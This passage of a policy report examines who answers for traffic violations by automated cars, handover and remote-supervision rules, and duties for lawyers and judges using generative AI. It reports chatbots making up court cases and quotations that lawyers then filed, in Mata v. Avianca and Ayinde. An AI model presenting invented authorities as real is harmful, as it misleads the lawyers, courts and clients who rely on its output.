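| California | Driver | Probably the person in the driver's seat, whom state law calls the operator | Manufacturer, by a notice to the state's motor vehicle department |
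| Texas | Driver | Owner, or the holder of a state authorisation | Owner, or the holder of a state authorisation |
| Japan (present law) | Driver | Person in the driver's seat, if at fault | Permit holder, before the prefecture's commission |

*Who answers for the traffic violation itself. Compensation and serious crimes follow other rules.*

The laws agree on who is responsible at level 2, and none of them holds the passengers responsible at level 4. They differ most at level 3, where the person in the driver's seat is allowed not to drive. Under China's draft and the British Act, that person is not responsible for the car's driving. In California and Japan, that person is still legally the operator or driver, though a Japanese court might find that someone who used the system properly was not at fault.

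Texas is the exception, because the owner can be ticketed even at level 3. That looks unfair by the Delft group's ordering of responsibility, authority and ability, because the owner can't correct the software. In the rule's defence, the police can trace the owner from the number plate without the company's data, and speed cameras in many countries already work this way. The owner could try to recover the money from the manufacturer, but few people will sue a car company over a traffic ticket.

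The Chinese draft is fairer because it sends the ticket closer to the people who can fix the fault, but it requires reliable evidence of whether the system was on. A rule that doesn't need this evidence is simpler and more certain, but it can penalize the wrong person. For a privately owned level 3 car, a reasonable compromise would be to send the ticket to the owner first and let them pass it to the manufacturer with one click. The manufacturer would then have to prove that its system was off.

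### Whether a company's responsibility is human responsibility

If a level 4 taxi runs a red light, only a company answers for it under three of the five laws, as the manufacturer, authorised entity or operator. Under the other two, it will nearly always be a company in practice. A bill that requires a responsible *human* seems to differ from all five.

One reason to let a company answer for a self-driving car is that no single person decides the car will run a particular red light. Some people choose the training data, others design the tests, and a manager approves the release based on reports that summarise the work of hundreds of people. If the law required one guilty individual, the blame would probably fall on a junior tester or a remote supervisor who had very little control. Only the company has the combined knowledge and can also change the software in every car or take the whole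 fleet off the road immediately. Its decisions are still made by people, who will have to explain themselves to a board if the regulator withdraws a permit. Patients already rely on drug companies in much the same way, without knowing who designed the trials.

Conversely, a company can be legally responsible when none of the people in it was in control. For example, the engineers may know that the cars misread dimmed traffic lights but think that release decisions belong to management, while the managers accept responsibility for releases but have never heard of the problem. The company can then be fined even though no one person had both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility that tracing requires. Shareholders bear the fine, and perhaps customers do too through higher fares, while the manager who approved the release may have moved to a competitor. A family whose child was hit may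 not feel that a payment from the company means anyone has answered for the harm.

Both arguments seem right about different things. A company can bear final responsibility because that is a legal position. Paying doesn't show that the company had its cars under meaningful human control, and a legislature that also wants control has to examine what happens inside the company. The British Act partly does this by letting the regulator require the company to name an individual responsible for its safety information. That person can be prosecuted if the company hides or falsifies the information, unless they took reasonable care to prevent it. China's chapter on automated vehicles doesn't provide for such a person.

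A drafter could amend Article 97 in a couple of sentences to require the manufacturer to appoint a manager who receives the record of every violation, understands the system well enough to spot patterns, and can suspend the self-driving function in a city without the sales department's approval. The company would also have to tell the regulator whenever someone overruled that manager, because otherwise the appointment would mostly give the company someone to dismiss after a crash.

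## Handing control between vehicle, driver and remote supervisor

Most rules on responsibility for an automated car depend on knowing who was driving. This is hardest to determine during a handover, when the system may be close to its limit and the person inside may still be putting down a phone. A driverless taxi has no one inside to take over, so any human help comes from a remote centre, where one person may be responsible for dozens of cars.

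### A handover step by step

A level 3 car may be driving itself along a motorway while its owner watches a film on the dashboard screen. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out in detail what has to happen when the system can't continue. The regulation covers automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic.

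1. *The system nears a limit.* It may know about the limit in advance, as with the owner's motorway exit, which the regulation calls a "planned event". Roadworks, bad weather and missing lane markings are "unplanned events", which are likely to happen at some point but which the system can't schedule.
2. *It issues a takeover request.* The film stops automatically. The car shows a visual warning and adds a sound or a vibration, and must make the warning more insistent within four seconds. It also has to manage the wipers, lights and demister so that the owner can see out.
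3. *It checks the person.* This check runs throughout the journey. The system looks for signs such as blinking or deliberate head movements, and unless it has found at least two kinds in the past 30 seconds it treats the driver as unavailable and gives a warning. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, a takeover request must follow. Leaving the seat or undoing the belt also triggers one.
4. *It keeps driving and waits.* The driver normally has at least ten seconds. During that time the system still has to handle traffic, and it must confirm that the driver is attentive before it lets go of the steering.
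5. *It makes a minimal risk manoeuvre.* If nobody takes over, the car switches on its hazard lights and slows to a stop, in its own lane or on the hard shoulder. After a severe failure it may start this manoeuvre without waiting ten seconds.

A system approved for speeds above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, because a car that stops in a fast lane endangers the traffic behind it.

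The third step is the weak one. Somebody absorbed in a film still blinks and moves their head, so the system will count them as available even if they don't know that a motorcycle is coming up behind. The attention check before the system hands over control is better because it can include where the driver is looking, but it can't establish what the driver has understood, which is the knowledge item on the checklist.

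### The newer UN rules and China's standard

Regulation 157 covers only one kind of system on one kind of road. The global rules the UN adopted in June 2026 are broader and include a shared method for validating automated vehicles, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They consist of UN Regulation 185, for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, and Global Technical Regulation 26, which also reaches countries outside that arrangement, such as China and the United States.

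Regulation 185 is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave governments six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027.

The new rules distinguish systems that need a "fallback user", who must resume driving on request, from systems that don't. According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a blog post by a vehicle security company, a system that needs a fallback user must check that this person is ready before handing over control. If the person is missing or doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition". Drafting corrections listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" with this phrase in part of the text. "Mitigated" is more accurate, because a car stopped on a motorway is rarely at minimal risk.

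China's mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, covers level 3 and level 4 systems but not automated parking. It applies to new models from 1 July 2027. Models already approved must comply by 1 August 2028, according to Internet Info Agency's (2026) report on the June draft.

The standard measures the system against a qualified and attentive human driver. A level 3 system must also monitor whether the person inside is able to take over, and must execute a minimal risk manoeuvre if they don't respond (China Daily, *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled*, 2026). Manufacturers must tell users about the system's limits and about changes in the user's role, and may use the car's display to do so (蔺, *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测*, 2026). In *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, SESEC, a European standards office in China, considers these duties to inform users stronger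 than the UN's.

The ministry's earlier draft, from February 2026, called for sensors to confirm that the driver was present and alert, and for instruction before anyone first activated the system, EVMagz reported. Under the same draft, a car whose driver ignored the request could move itself somewhere that didn't hinder traffic, according to Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026).

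| Rule | Where it applies | Check on the person | If nobody takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157 | Lane keeping on motorway-type roads, up to 130 km/h | Seat, belt, signs of availability, then attention | Minimal risk manoeuvre, normally after at least ten seconds |
| UN Regulation 185 (not yet in force) | Automated driving systems generally | Readiness, where the system needs a fallback user | Fallback to a mitigated risk condition |
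| GB 44721-2026 (from July 2027) | Level 3 and 4 systems, except parking | Ability to take over, at level 3 | Minimal risk manoeuvre |

Code of China's *GB/T 44721-2024 Intelligent and connected vehicle* (2024), a voluntary Chinese standard, also allowed a system to temporarily suspend or suppress its response to a driver's action that created a critical risk of collision. The maker had to clearly define the conditions for doing so. This might save a sleepy driver who wakes up and wrenches the wheel. But the driver has no authority over the car for that moment, so a court shouldn't treat them as in control just because their hands were on the wheel.

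### How far a car travels in ten seconds

A car at 120 km/h covers about 33 metres a second, so it travels about 333 metres in a ten-second takeover period. Regulation 157 aims to keep braking during the minimal risk manoeuvre to no more than 4 metres per second squared. At that rate the car needs another 8.3 seconds and 139 metres to stop:

33.3² ÷ (2 × 4) ≈ 139 metres

If no one answers the request, the car therefore travels about 472 metres from the first warning to a standstill, assuming that it holds its speed while it waits.

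That is further than many car sensors can reliably identify an obstacle, so the system can't rely on a ten-second takeover request to avoid a lorry that has stopped around a bend. The regulation treats a collision risk as "imminent" when braking at less than 5 metres per second squared can no longer prevent the crash. For a stationary obstacle at 120 km/h, that is about 111 metres away, or 3.3 seconds before impact. From there the system has to brake or swerve by itself. The human in a level 3 car is a backup for problems that develop slowly, and a car that relied on the driver for sudden ones would in effect be level 2.

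### How long people take

Researchers usually measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first real braking or steering input. The largest review, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019) by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, combined 520 average takeover times from 129 studies. These averages had a mean of 2.7 seconds and ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds.

Drivers took longer to take over when they were holding a device such as a phone, or doing something else that needed their eyes. They were quicker in urgent situations, when they had already done a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request included a sound or vibration. The urgency effect makes the 2.7-second figure look better than it should, because many of the experiments put an obstacle right in front of people who knew they were in a driving study.

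In conditions where drivers were slow on average, their takeover times also varied widely. This matters for a safety rule because a crash will probably involve one of the slow drivers. In Eriksson and Stanton's *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), 26 people in a simulator took over at about 110 km/h in non-emergency conditions. The median time was 4.6 seconds with nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds while reading, but the slowest response took nearly 26 seconds, long enough for a car under Regulation 157 to come to a complete stop.

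Drivers also need time to drive well again after they take back the controls. In *Transitioning to manual driving requires additional time after automation deactivation* (2018), Vogelpohl, Kühn and colleagues found that about 90% of heavily distracted drivers had switched the automation off within seven to eight seconds, but it took 12 to 15 seconds before the same proportion had looked at a mirror and the speedometer. In an earlier simulator study, *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

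| Seconds after the request or switch-off | Distance at 120 km/h | What the studies and rules put there |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | 91 m | Mean first response in the 129 studies |
| 7 to 8 | 233 to 267 m | 90% of distracted drivers have switched off the automation |
| 10 | 333 m | Earliest normal start of the minimal risk manoeuvre |
| 12 to 15 | 400 to 500 m | 90% of distracted drivers have checked a mirror and their speed |
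| 35 to 40 | 1.2 to 1.3 km | Steering is steady again |

There is little evidence that the law should allow drivers more time to take over. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving* (Weaver and DeLucia, 2022) pooled 51 experiments from 48 articles and found only weak evidence that shorter time limits made takeovers worse. What else the driver was doing had a clearer effect, especially if it used the same senses or movements as driving. Extra information on the display during the takeover didn't help, at least in the forms researchers had tried.

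These results seem to favour limiting what people do at level 3 over adding seconds to the countdown. Cutting off the film on the car's own screen would help, but drivers could still hold a phone, which is one of the activities that slow them down. The experiments also concern cases where the car gives a warning. When George and colleagues had the automation fail silently, drivers had to notice the danger themselves, and a rule about takeover periods would not have given them any time.

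### When the system lets go just before the crash

In 2022 NHTSA published an analysis of 16 crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot had hit emergency or roadworks vehicles. On average, Autopilot disengaged less than one second before impact. Software may well disengage when it detects a situation it can't handle, so the timing doesn't prove that Tesla wanted to shift the blame. Autopilot is also a level 2 system, so the driver was supposed to be watching the road anyway.

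Under a rule like the one in China's draft traffic law, the same behaviour at level 3 could shift responsibility to a person who had no time to look up and brake.

Regulation 157 addresses the problem through the design of the car. It accepts that the system won't avoid every collision, but requires that even then it "shall not deactivate or unreasonably switch the control strategy". A car whose system switches off just before a collision therefore breaks the conditions of its approval. The rule is good, but it doesn't settle who pays or gets the ticket when a car breaks it.

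It also doesn't cover a human who takes over too late, the case that worries Zheng Fei. Suppose the system misreads a lane closure and steers towards the barrier. The driver grabs the wheel 1.5 seconds before impact and hits a car in the next lane. Penalising the driver would make it legally safer to do nothing than to try to help. The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the international motoring federation, says responsibility shouldn't pass to the user while the system is driving, but responsibility is harder to assign in the few seconds after the system stops.

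One proposal is to make the situation rarer. Zhang Li, interviewed by 安, wants the car to keep prompting the person inside whenever conditions approach the limit of what it can safely handle. Zhang also suggests that the law could list the situations in which nobody may activate the system. Both ideas would help in fog or heavy rain, but not when the system misreads the road without detecting the error.

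The remaining cases need a time window that continues after the human takes over. NHTSA already uses one for crash reports, requiring companies to report certain crashes if the automation was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash. A liability rule could similarly presume that if a crash happens within, say, 15 seconds after a handover, the danger arose while the system was in control. The manufacturer would then have to prove otherwise. The 15 seconds would match the time most distracted drivers needed to check a mirror and their speed.

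Such a window should be a presumption rather than a fixed rule, because manufacturers could object to answering for people who take over for no reason and drive badly. A company should be able to rebut the presumption easily if it can show that the road was clear, the handover was calm and the driver then overtook recklessly.

### Remote driving and remote advice

A car with nobody at the wheel can't hand control to a passenger. It can stop or get help from outside, which comes in two quite different forms.

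In *remote driving*, a person outside the car steers, brakes and accelerates using video from it. That person is in practice the driver and can control only one car at a time. Germany has allowed remote driving on public roads since December 2025, under a five-year trial ordinance separate from its rules for autonomous vehicles. In *remote advice*, the software keeps driving while the person answers a question, suggests a route or orders a stop.

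Remote driving depends on the connection. If video takes a quarter of a second to reach the remote driver and the command takes another quarter to return, a car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres during those delays, plus the distance it covers while the driver reacts. If the connection fails, the car has no driver. Both problems are tolerable when the remote supervisor only advises the car, provided that the car is already driving slowly or standing somewhere safe while it waits.

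China's new standard seems to use this distinction. The June draft permitted remote assistance for level 4 cars, but Internet Info Agency reported that a car must manage risks without relying on that assistance for the driving itself. Some local rules go further. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide, says Chongqing's legislation expressly includes a remote safety officer taking over a vehicle through a cloud platform.

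A driverless car has to obey police officers, but it may not understand their gestures. A British proposal for guidance on the new UN rules, recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), would let a car with a fallback user hand control to that person. For other cars, the manufacturer could use remote intervention or let the officer drive.

### Supervisors in Germany and Japan

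Since 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has provided for a technical supervisor (*Technische Aufsicht*) for vehicles that drive in approved areas with no one on board. The supervisor must be human. They can switch off the vehicle's autonomous function and approve manoeuvres, but they don't have to watch the vehicle continuously.

If the vehicle meets something it can't handle within its rules, such as a lorry blocking a lane marked with a solid line, it puts itself in a safe state. It then proposes a way round and sends the supervisor enough data to approve or reject the proposal. The vehicle must also check any manoeuvre the supervisor orders and refuse any that would endanger someone.

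So the supervisor's job is approval, although the term "remote supervision" suggests monitoring. They answer a specific question about one stationary vehicle and have time to think. An ordinance requires them to have a technical qualification, for example in vehicle or electrical engineering, which fits the competence item better than a driving licence would. The law's main weakness is that it sets no maximum number of vehicles per supervisor. The owner must ensure that the supervisor can do the job, but an inspector has no simple figure to check.

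In Japan, the supervisor's role is closer to monitoring. An operator with a level 4 permit must appoint a "specified automated operation supervisor", who either rides in the vehicle or watches it through remote equipment. If the equipment isn't working properly, the supervisor must end the automated operation at once. After an accident, the supervisor must alert the emergency services and send someone to the scene.

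The first service under these rules opened in 2023 in the town of Eiheiji, where one supervisor watched up to three small carts running at about 12 km/h along roughly two kilometres of a former railway line. These are about the easiest conditions for remote supervision, since a cart at that speed moves just over three metres a second. Even so, one of the carts hit an unattended bicycle that October, and the operator suspended the service for several months. The supervisor could follow the carts on screen but couldn't catch every mistake in time.

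### What robotaxi companies have disclosed

Robotaxi companies have each remote worker watch far more cars. In February 2026 Waymo told Senator Ed Markey that it had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at any time for a fleet of around 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The staff worked in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. Waymo put the typical one-way delay on the connection at about 150 milliseconds from its American centres and 250 from abroad. It said its staff advise the cars and don't drive them, while Tesla told the senator that its staff could drive a car remotely at low speed as a last resort.

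Cruise, the General Motors robotaxi company that has since closed, said in 2023 that it had one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, that its cars were getting help 2 to 4% of the time, and that staff answered 98% of requests within three seconds. These figures are consistent, because 20 cars that each need help 3% of the time keep one person busy for 60% of a shift. A Waymo assistant with 43 active cars could spend at most 2.3% of a shift on each, on average. Sharing an assistant among many cars therefore works only if the cars rarely need help and don't all need it at once.

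During the San Francisco power cut in December 2025, Waymo's cars could treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm this. Waymo said that the outage caused a spike in requests and that some cars waited too long for an answer. If 300 cars in a fleet of 3,000 each requested one minute of help at the same moment, 70 people would need more than four minutes to help them all.

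Remote staff also make mistakes. The Waymo that moved off on red in front of a moped rider had received a wrong instruction from a remote worker. Under the German rule, the car should have checked the instruction and refused it. That safeguard would be worth copying, although it only helps if the software can detect what the human missed.

Chinese cities have set much lower limits on how many test and demonstration vehicles one remote safety officer can supervise. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, Shanghai's October 2026 rules require one officer per vehicle by default, or one for up to three with approval. If a driverless vehicle gets stuck, the company must get someone to it within 15 minutes. Jiangmen, in Guangdong province, requires at least one officer for every three vehicles.

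| Arrangement | What the person can see | How fast they can act | Vehicles per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 driver | The road itself, after looking up | Usually within seconds, but fully in control only much later | 1 |
| Remote driver | Video, with a delay | Reaction time plus about half a second on a slow connection | 1 |
| German technical supervisor | Data on a stopped vehicle and its proposed manoeuvre | As slowly as the stopping place allows | No fixed limit |
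| Japanese supervisor in Eiheiji | Live pictures from slow carts | In time for a stop order, but not for every collision | Up to 3 |
| Shanghai remote safety officer | Remote view of test vehicles | Remotely at once, and on the spot within 15 minutes | 1, or up to 3 with approval |
| Waymo remote assistance | Images and a question from the car | Seconds normally, far longer in a surge | About 43 |

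The German arrangement is the soundest on paper because people are good at judging an unusual situation that isn't changing. Waymo's is similar, and a ratio of one person to 43 cars isn't reckless in itself if the cars stop somewhere safe while they wait. Under Shanghai's stricter ratio, one person watching three moving vehicles on a screen will still miss most sudden dangers and be bored for much of the day.

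A regulator would therefore do better to limit the waiting time than the number of cars. It could require a company to answer 99% of requests within ten seconds on a normal day, and to show in an unannounced drill that it can cope when every car in one district sends a request at once. A company that failed the drill could hire more staff or run fewer cars. It could also improve the software so that the cars needed help less often, in which case the regulator would have to repeat the drill after each major update.

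## Rules for lawyers and judges who use AI

Rules for lawyers who use AI mostly require a lawyer to approve the AI's work. They build on older duties that apply when lawyers hand work to clerks and trainees.

### Duties older than the software

The American Bar Association (ABA), the largest national body of US lawyers, publishes model rules of conduct that the states have adopted with local changes. Four of the duties in these rules apply directly to AI. Lawyers must be competent, which includes keeping up with the technology they use. They must supervise the people who help them and take responsibility for the result. They may not make false statements to a court, and they must keep what they learn about a client confidential.

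Lawyers in England have similar duties. Solicitors, the lawyers who usually deal with the client and run the case, remain accountable under their code for work that others do on their behalf.

These duties were enough for a court to punish the first well-known misuse of a chatbot. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York federal court couldn't find seven of the cases a lawyer had cited, so it ordered the legal team to produce them. The lawyer asked ChatGPT to summarise the cases, which ChatGPT had made up, and the team gave the court the summaries as if they were excerpts. The judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 under an ordinary rule that whoever signs a filing vouches for it.

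### Opinion 512 and what followed

In July 2024 the ABA's ethics committee applied the model rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. The opinion is only advice, but state bars and courts often follow such opinions.

The committee said that how much a lawyer must review AI output depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer with many contracts to summarise may first test the tool on a few, comparing each summary with the contract. If the tool does well, the lawyer needn't read all the other contracts. Lawyers must check the accuracy of anything they submit to a court, including the citations. They may not rely on AI alone for work that needs their own judgement, such as advising clients or negotiating clients' claims.

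The committee worried that if a tool learns from what users type, it could reveal one client's secrets in an answer to somebody else. A lawyer needs the client's informed consent before using such a tool, and a standard paragraph in the engagement letter is not enough.

The opinion also lets lawyers who bill by the hour charge for the 15 minutes spent instructing the tool and for the time spent checking its draft, but not for the hours it saved. Careful checking therefore earns these lawyers more, but it loses money for lawyers on a fixed fee. For that reason, a regulator choosing which files to inspect might start with fixed-fee work.

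Later rules have been more specific. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a southern US state that changed its court rules to require filings to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". Even paid specialist tools can hallucinate, meaning they make up content. UNC Law Library cites research by Magesh and colleagues in which legal research products that look up real documents before answering still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Those tests date from 2024, so current products probably do better.

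### California's Senate Bill 574

California went further by putting lawyers' duties into a statute. The governor signed Senate Bill 574 on 30 September 2026, after the Assembly passed it 75–0 and the Senate accepted the final wording 39–0. The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), gives no start date, so the law should take effect on 1 January 2027, like most California laws signed this year.

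The bill adds a section to the Business and Professions Code that begins with a ban: an attorney may not delegate the practice of law to generative AI. It doesn't define the practice of law, so it is unclear whether a lawyer who glances at an AI-written letter of advice and sends it has delegated anything. Lawyers who use AI as an aid have three more duties:

- They must keep confidential, personal identifying and other nonpublic information out of an AI system unless access to it is limited to themselves and people they have authorised, who must be under a duty of confidentiality.
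- They must take reasonable steps to verify the output, including every case and statutory citation, and to correct errors in anything they use.
- They must disclose the use of generative AI to the court for all documents they submit, and consider disclosing it in content they provide to the public.

A stricter rule for citations goes into the Code of Civil Procedure. No paper filed in any court may contain a citation that "an attorney responsible for submitting the pleading has not personally verified", whether or not AI supplied the citation.

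The legislature changed the bill several times, and some summaries still describe older versions. The version history in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026) shows the main differences.

| Subject | Earlier version | Signed text |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation | No ban for attorneys | No delegating the practice of law to generative AI |
| Citations | "The attorney" responsible must have "personally read and verified" them | "An attorney" responsible must have "personally verified" them |
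| Client information | Not in a "public" AI system | Not in any system with unrestricted access |
| Arbitrators | Must assume responsibility for all aspects of an award | Clause removed |
| Judges | Must disclose any reliance on generative AI in a ruling | Clause removed |

Removing the word "read" may be the most important change. A lawyer can verify that a case exists and has the right name and date without reading it. That check catches invented cases, but not a real case that decides something other than what the lawyer cites it for. The duty to take reasonable steps may still require reading the case, though "reasonable" leaves more room for argument than "personally read" did.

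Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances*, a law firm's note, records the late change from "the attorney" to "an attorney". The change was presumably meant to let one lawyer check the citations for the whole team. But the literal wording could require every lawyer on the team to check them, because a citation that one lawyer has verified and another hasn't is still one that an attorney has not verified. Only the first reading would excuse someone like the Delaware local counsel if a colleague had done the checking.

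The confidentiality rule is stricter than Opinion 512 in that it has no exception for clients who consent. It also counts the addresses and phone numbers of parties and witnesses as personal identifying information. A lawyer could argue that "other nonpublic information" implies an exemption for details already on the public record, but the section contains no explicit exemption for them.

The disclosure duty sets no minimum amount of AI use, so a lawyer who asked a chatbot to shorten one paragraph must apparently disclose it, just like one who had it write the whole brief. If most filings soon carry the same disclosure, judges will learn little from it. A rule requiring lawyers to state what they used AI for and who checked the result would have been more useful.

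#### What a breach costs

Senate Bill 574 sets no fine of its own. A lawyer who violates the duties in the Business and Professions Code risks discipline by the State Bar. For an unverified citation, a judge can also impose a sanction under the existing rules on improper filings. The sanction may be a fine, an order to pay the other side's costs or a nonmonetary penalty, but it can be no more severe than needed to deter a repeat. The lawyer's firm normally shares the responsibility.

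The existing rules also let lawyers avoid the sanction by withdrawing or correcting a challenged paper within 21 days, even when the judge raises the problem. This window saves court time, a concern in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 574* (2026), which predicted extra motions and sanctions proceedings. But it also lets a lawyer file unchecked citations, wait to see if anyone notices, and fix them without being sanctioned under this section. Courts may still punish the lawyer under other powers. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 over made-up quotations.

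The section also doesn't apply to motions about discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, so it doesn't cover invented cases cited in them. The amendment seems to contain a numbering error as well. The section has long protected clients who have a lawyer from fines under "paragraph (2)", which used to cover unfounded legal arguments. The amendment moved legal arguments to paragraph (1) and made paragraph (2) the citation rule, but it didn't update the cross-reference. Clients can't be fined for their lawyers' fake citations, which is sensible, but they may have lost their protection against fines for their lawyers' unfounded arguments.

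### Decisions reserved to arbitrators and judges

An arbitrator is a private judge whom the parties choose, or a court appoints, to settle a dispute outside court. Under Senate Bill 574, arbitrators may not delegate "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI. Before relying on AI-generated information from outside the case record, they must tell the parties and, as far as practical, let them comment.

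This is a strong form of reserved decision, since "any part" could cover much of the preparation. If an arbitrator has 4,000 pages of evidence and reads only an AI summary, the software has determined which facts the arbitrator will weigh, much as SCHUFA's score largely determined the bank's decision. But the ban covers only AI that generates content such as text or images, so it may not cover a program that predicts a claim's value from past awards and outputs only a number.

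The bill sets no penalty for arbitrators who break its rule. A losing party can ask a court to set an award aside only on narrow grounds, and the bill doesn't add any. A drafter could fix this by making undisclosed delegation one of those grounds, which would also give the winning party a reason to care how the arbitrator works.

The legislature removed judges' duty to disclose AI use and told the Judicial Council, which makes rules for the state's courts, to revisit its existing standard on AI. A lawyer will have to disclose AI use in a one-page motion, but the statute does not require the judge who rules on it to disclose anything. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026) had listed both judges and lawyers among those who carelessly relied on AI. In October 2025, two US federal judges admitted in letters to the chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee that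 their staff had used AI in drafting rulings that the judges later withdrew.

Italy specifies more precisely which judicial decisions are reserved for humans. When AI is used in judicial work, Article 15 of Law 132 of 2025, in force since 10 October 2025, leaves to the magistrate every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing orders (Gazzetta Ufficiale, *Legge 23 settembre 2025 n. 132*, 2025). In Italy, "magistrate" includes prosecutors. The justice ministry regulates AI for administrative work, and until the EU's AI Act fully applies, the ordinary courts need the ministry's authorisation to use or test AI. An inspector can enforce the authorisation rule much more easily than the rule on reserved decisions, because unauthorised software on a court computer is easy to find.

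Court staff do much of the preparation. *Tra algoritmi e organizzazione della giustizia*, an article in an Italian legal journal, divides the work of judges' assistants into tasks that are highly automatable, tasks that need mixed supervision and tasks that cannot be automated. The last group includes critically assessing the software's output. If an assistant skips that step and the software's summary leaves out a witness, the judge still makes the decision reserved to judges, but on an incomplete file. A law requiring judges to look at the original evidence on every disputed fact would protect that decision better than repeating that it belongs to them.

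Other articles in Law 132 follow the same pattern. Public officials may use AI as support but remain solely responsible for their decisions. Doctors must always make the decisions on diagnosis and treatment, and patients have a right to know that AI is in use.

### How to tell that human work prevails

Article 13 of the Italian law applies to the "intellectual professions", such as law and accountancy. Professionals may use AI only for instrumental and supporting activities, and the intellectual work the client is paying for must predominate. They must also tell the client which AI systems they use, in clear, simple and exhaustive language. Italy's Civil Code already requires professionals to carry out an assignment themselves, though they may use helpers under their own direction and responsibility.

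The word "prevail" implies a comparison, but the article gives no unit of measurement. Suppose a client wants a commercial lease. The lawyer interviews the client for 40 minutes, the AI system drafts 20 pages in two minutes, and the lawyer spends 30 minutes reading the draft and rewrites two clauses. The lawyer did 97% of the work if it is measured by time, but very little if it is measured by words. Neither measure is much use to a regulator, because software is so fast that the human will almost always spend more time, and the software will almost always write more words.

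Regulators would do better to look at the choices that affect the client most. In a lease, these might be who pays for repairs, when the tenant can leave and how the rent rises. A regulator could pick ten of a lawyer's files at random and ask the lawyer to explain, without the tool, why each of those terms is there and which alternatives they rejected. A lawyer who did the thinking can answer in a few minutes, even if the software wrote every sentence, but one who only approved the drafts will soon struggle.

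That test measures whether the lawyer understood the work, which isn't quite the same as whether human work prevailed. The rule is also hard to apply to jobs with no difficult choices, like a reminder about an unpaid invoice, because they involve hardly any intellectual work that could prevail. A strict reading of Article 13 would keep AI out of the routine tasks where it does the least harm. Fabiano (2025), in *Alcune note su intelligenza artificiale e professioni intellettuali*, expects delicate problems in applying the new rules because of the particular nature of professional services.

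Article 13 has no penalty either, so enforcement depends on the professional bodies and on clients who complain. The tax publication Finanza e Fisco notes that Article 24 delegates further rules on professionals' use of AI to the government, which could supply a test and a penalty. For now the duty to inform clients is the easiest part to enforce, because it is easy to check whether the file contains a notice. But a firm that uses a dozen tools may find it hard to write a notice that is both simple and exhaustive.

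### The Ayinde ruling

England has no statute specifically on lawyers' use of AI, and its judges have relied on their power to discipline the lawyers who appear before them. In June 2025, two senior judges in the High Court decided a pair of cases in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey*.

In the first, a pupil barrister (a trainee advocate) acting for a man seeking emergency housing had cited five cases that don't exist. In the second, a claim for £89.4 million against a Qatari bank, a solicitor had relied on legal research that the client had done with AI tools. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that don't exist, including one attributed to the judge who was dealing with the application. Many of the real cases didn't contain the quoted words or support the argument, so checking only that each case existed would have missed much of the problem.

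The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' database of judgments, before they advise a client or address a court. The same applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research. The judges didn't think lawyers could materially reduce the risk by telling the tool not to give uncertain answers, which a tribunal had suggested.

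An ordinary web search is also a poor check. When the pupil's solicitors searched online for the five cases, they found them only in the earlier judgment that had condemned them and in reports about it. As courts issue more sanctions rulings, more invented cases will be mentioned on real web pages. UNC Law Library describes how legal databases have to choose how to represent such authorities.

The judges divided responsibility according to what each person knew and could do. They cleared the paralegal who had handled the emails, because she had passed everything on and followed instructions. Her supervising solicitor hadn't known the cases were fake, but the council's lawyers had written to say they couldn't find them. He then approved the pupil's draft reply, which dismissed the errors as "cosmetic", and the only change he asked for was from "I" to "we". The court referred him to his regulator.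 In the bank case, the court didn't refer a barrister who had seen the papers but hadn't put them before it.

The pupil denied using AI for the research, and nobody established where the five cases came from. The judges thought the pupil had either deliberately included fake citations or untruthfully denied using AI, and either would be contempt of court. They still decided against contempt proceedings, partly because such proceedings could not examine whether the people responsible for training and supervising the pupil had failed. An earlier judge had already ordered the pupil and the law centre to pay £2,000 each.

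Contempt can bring up to two years in prison, but the lawyer must know that the material is false or have no honest belief that it is true, so carelessness isn't enough. The solicitor in the bank case believed the citations were genuine, and he faced his regulator rather than prison. This division is reasonable, although it gives a lawyer who trusts a chatbot completely a better defence than one who has doubts and files anyway.

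The judges also noted that plenty of guidance on AI existed but hadn't worked. They told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical measures, and warned that courts would ask in future cases whether they had done so. Ahmed and Akhter write in *Managing AI at the coalface* that the Civil Justice Council has since set up a working group to consider changing the procedural rules.

### The size of sanctions and the number of cases

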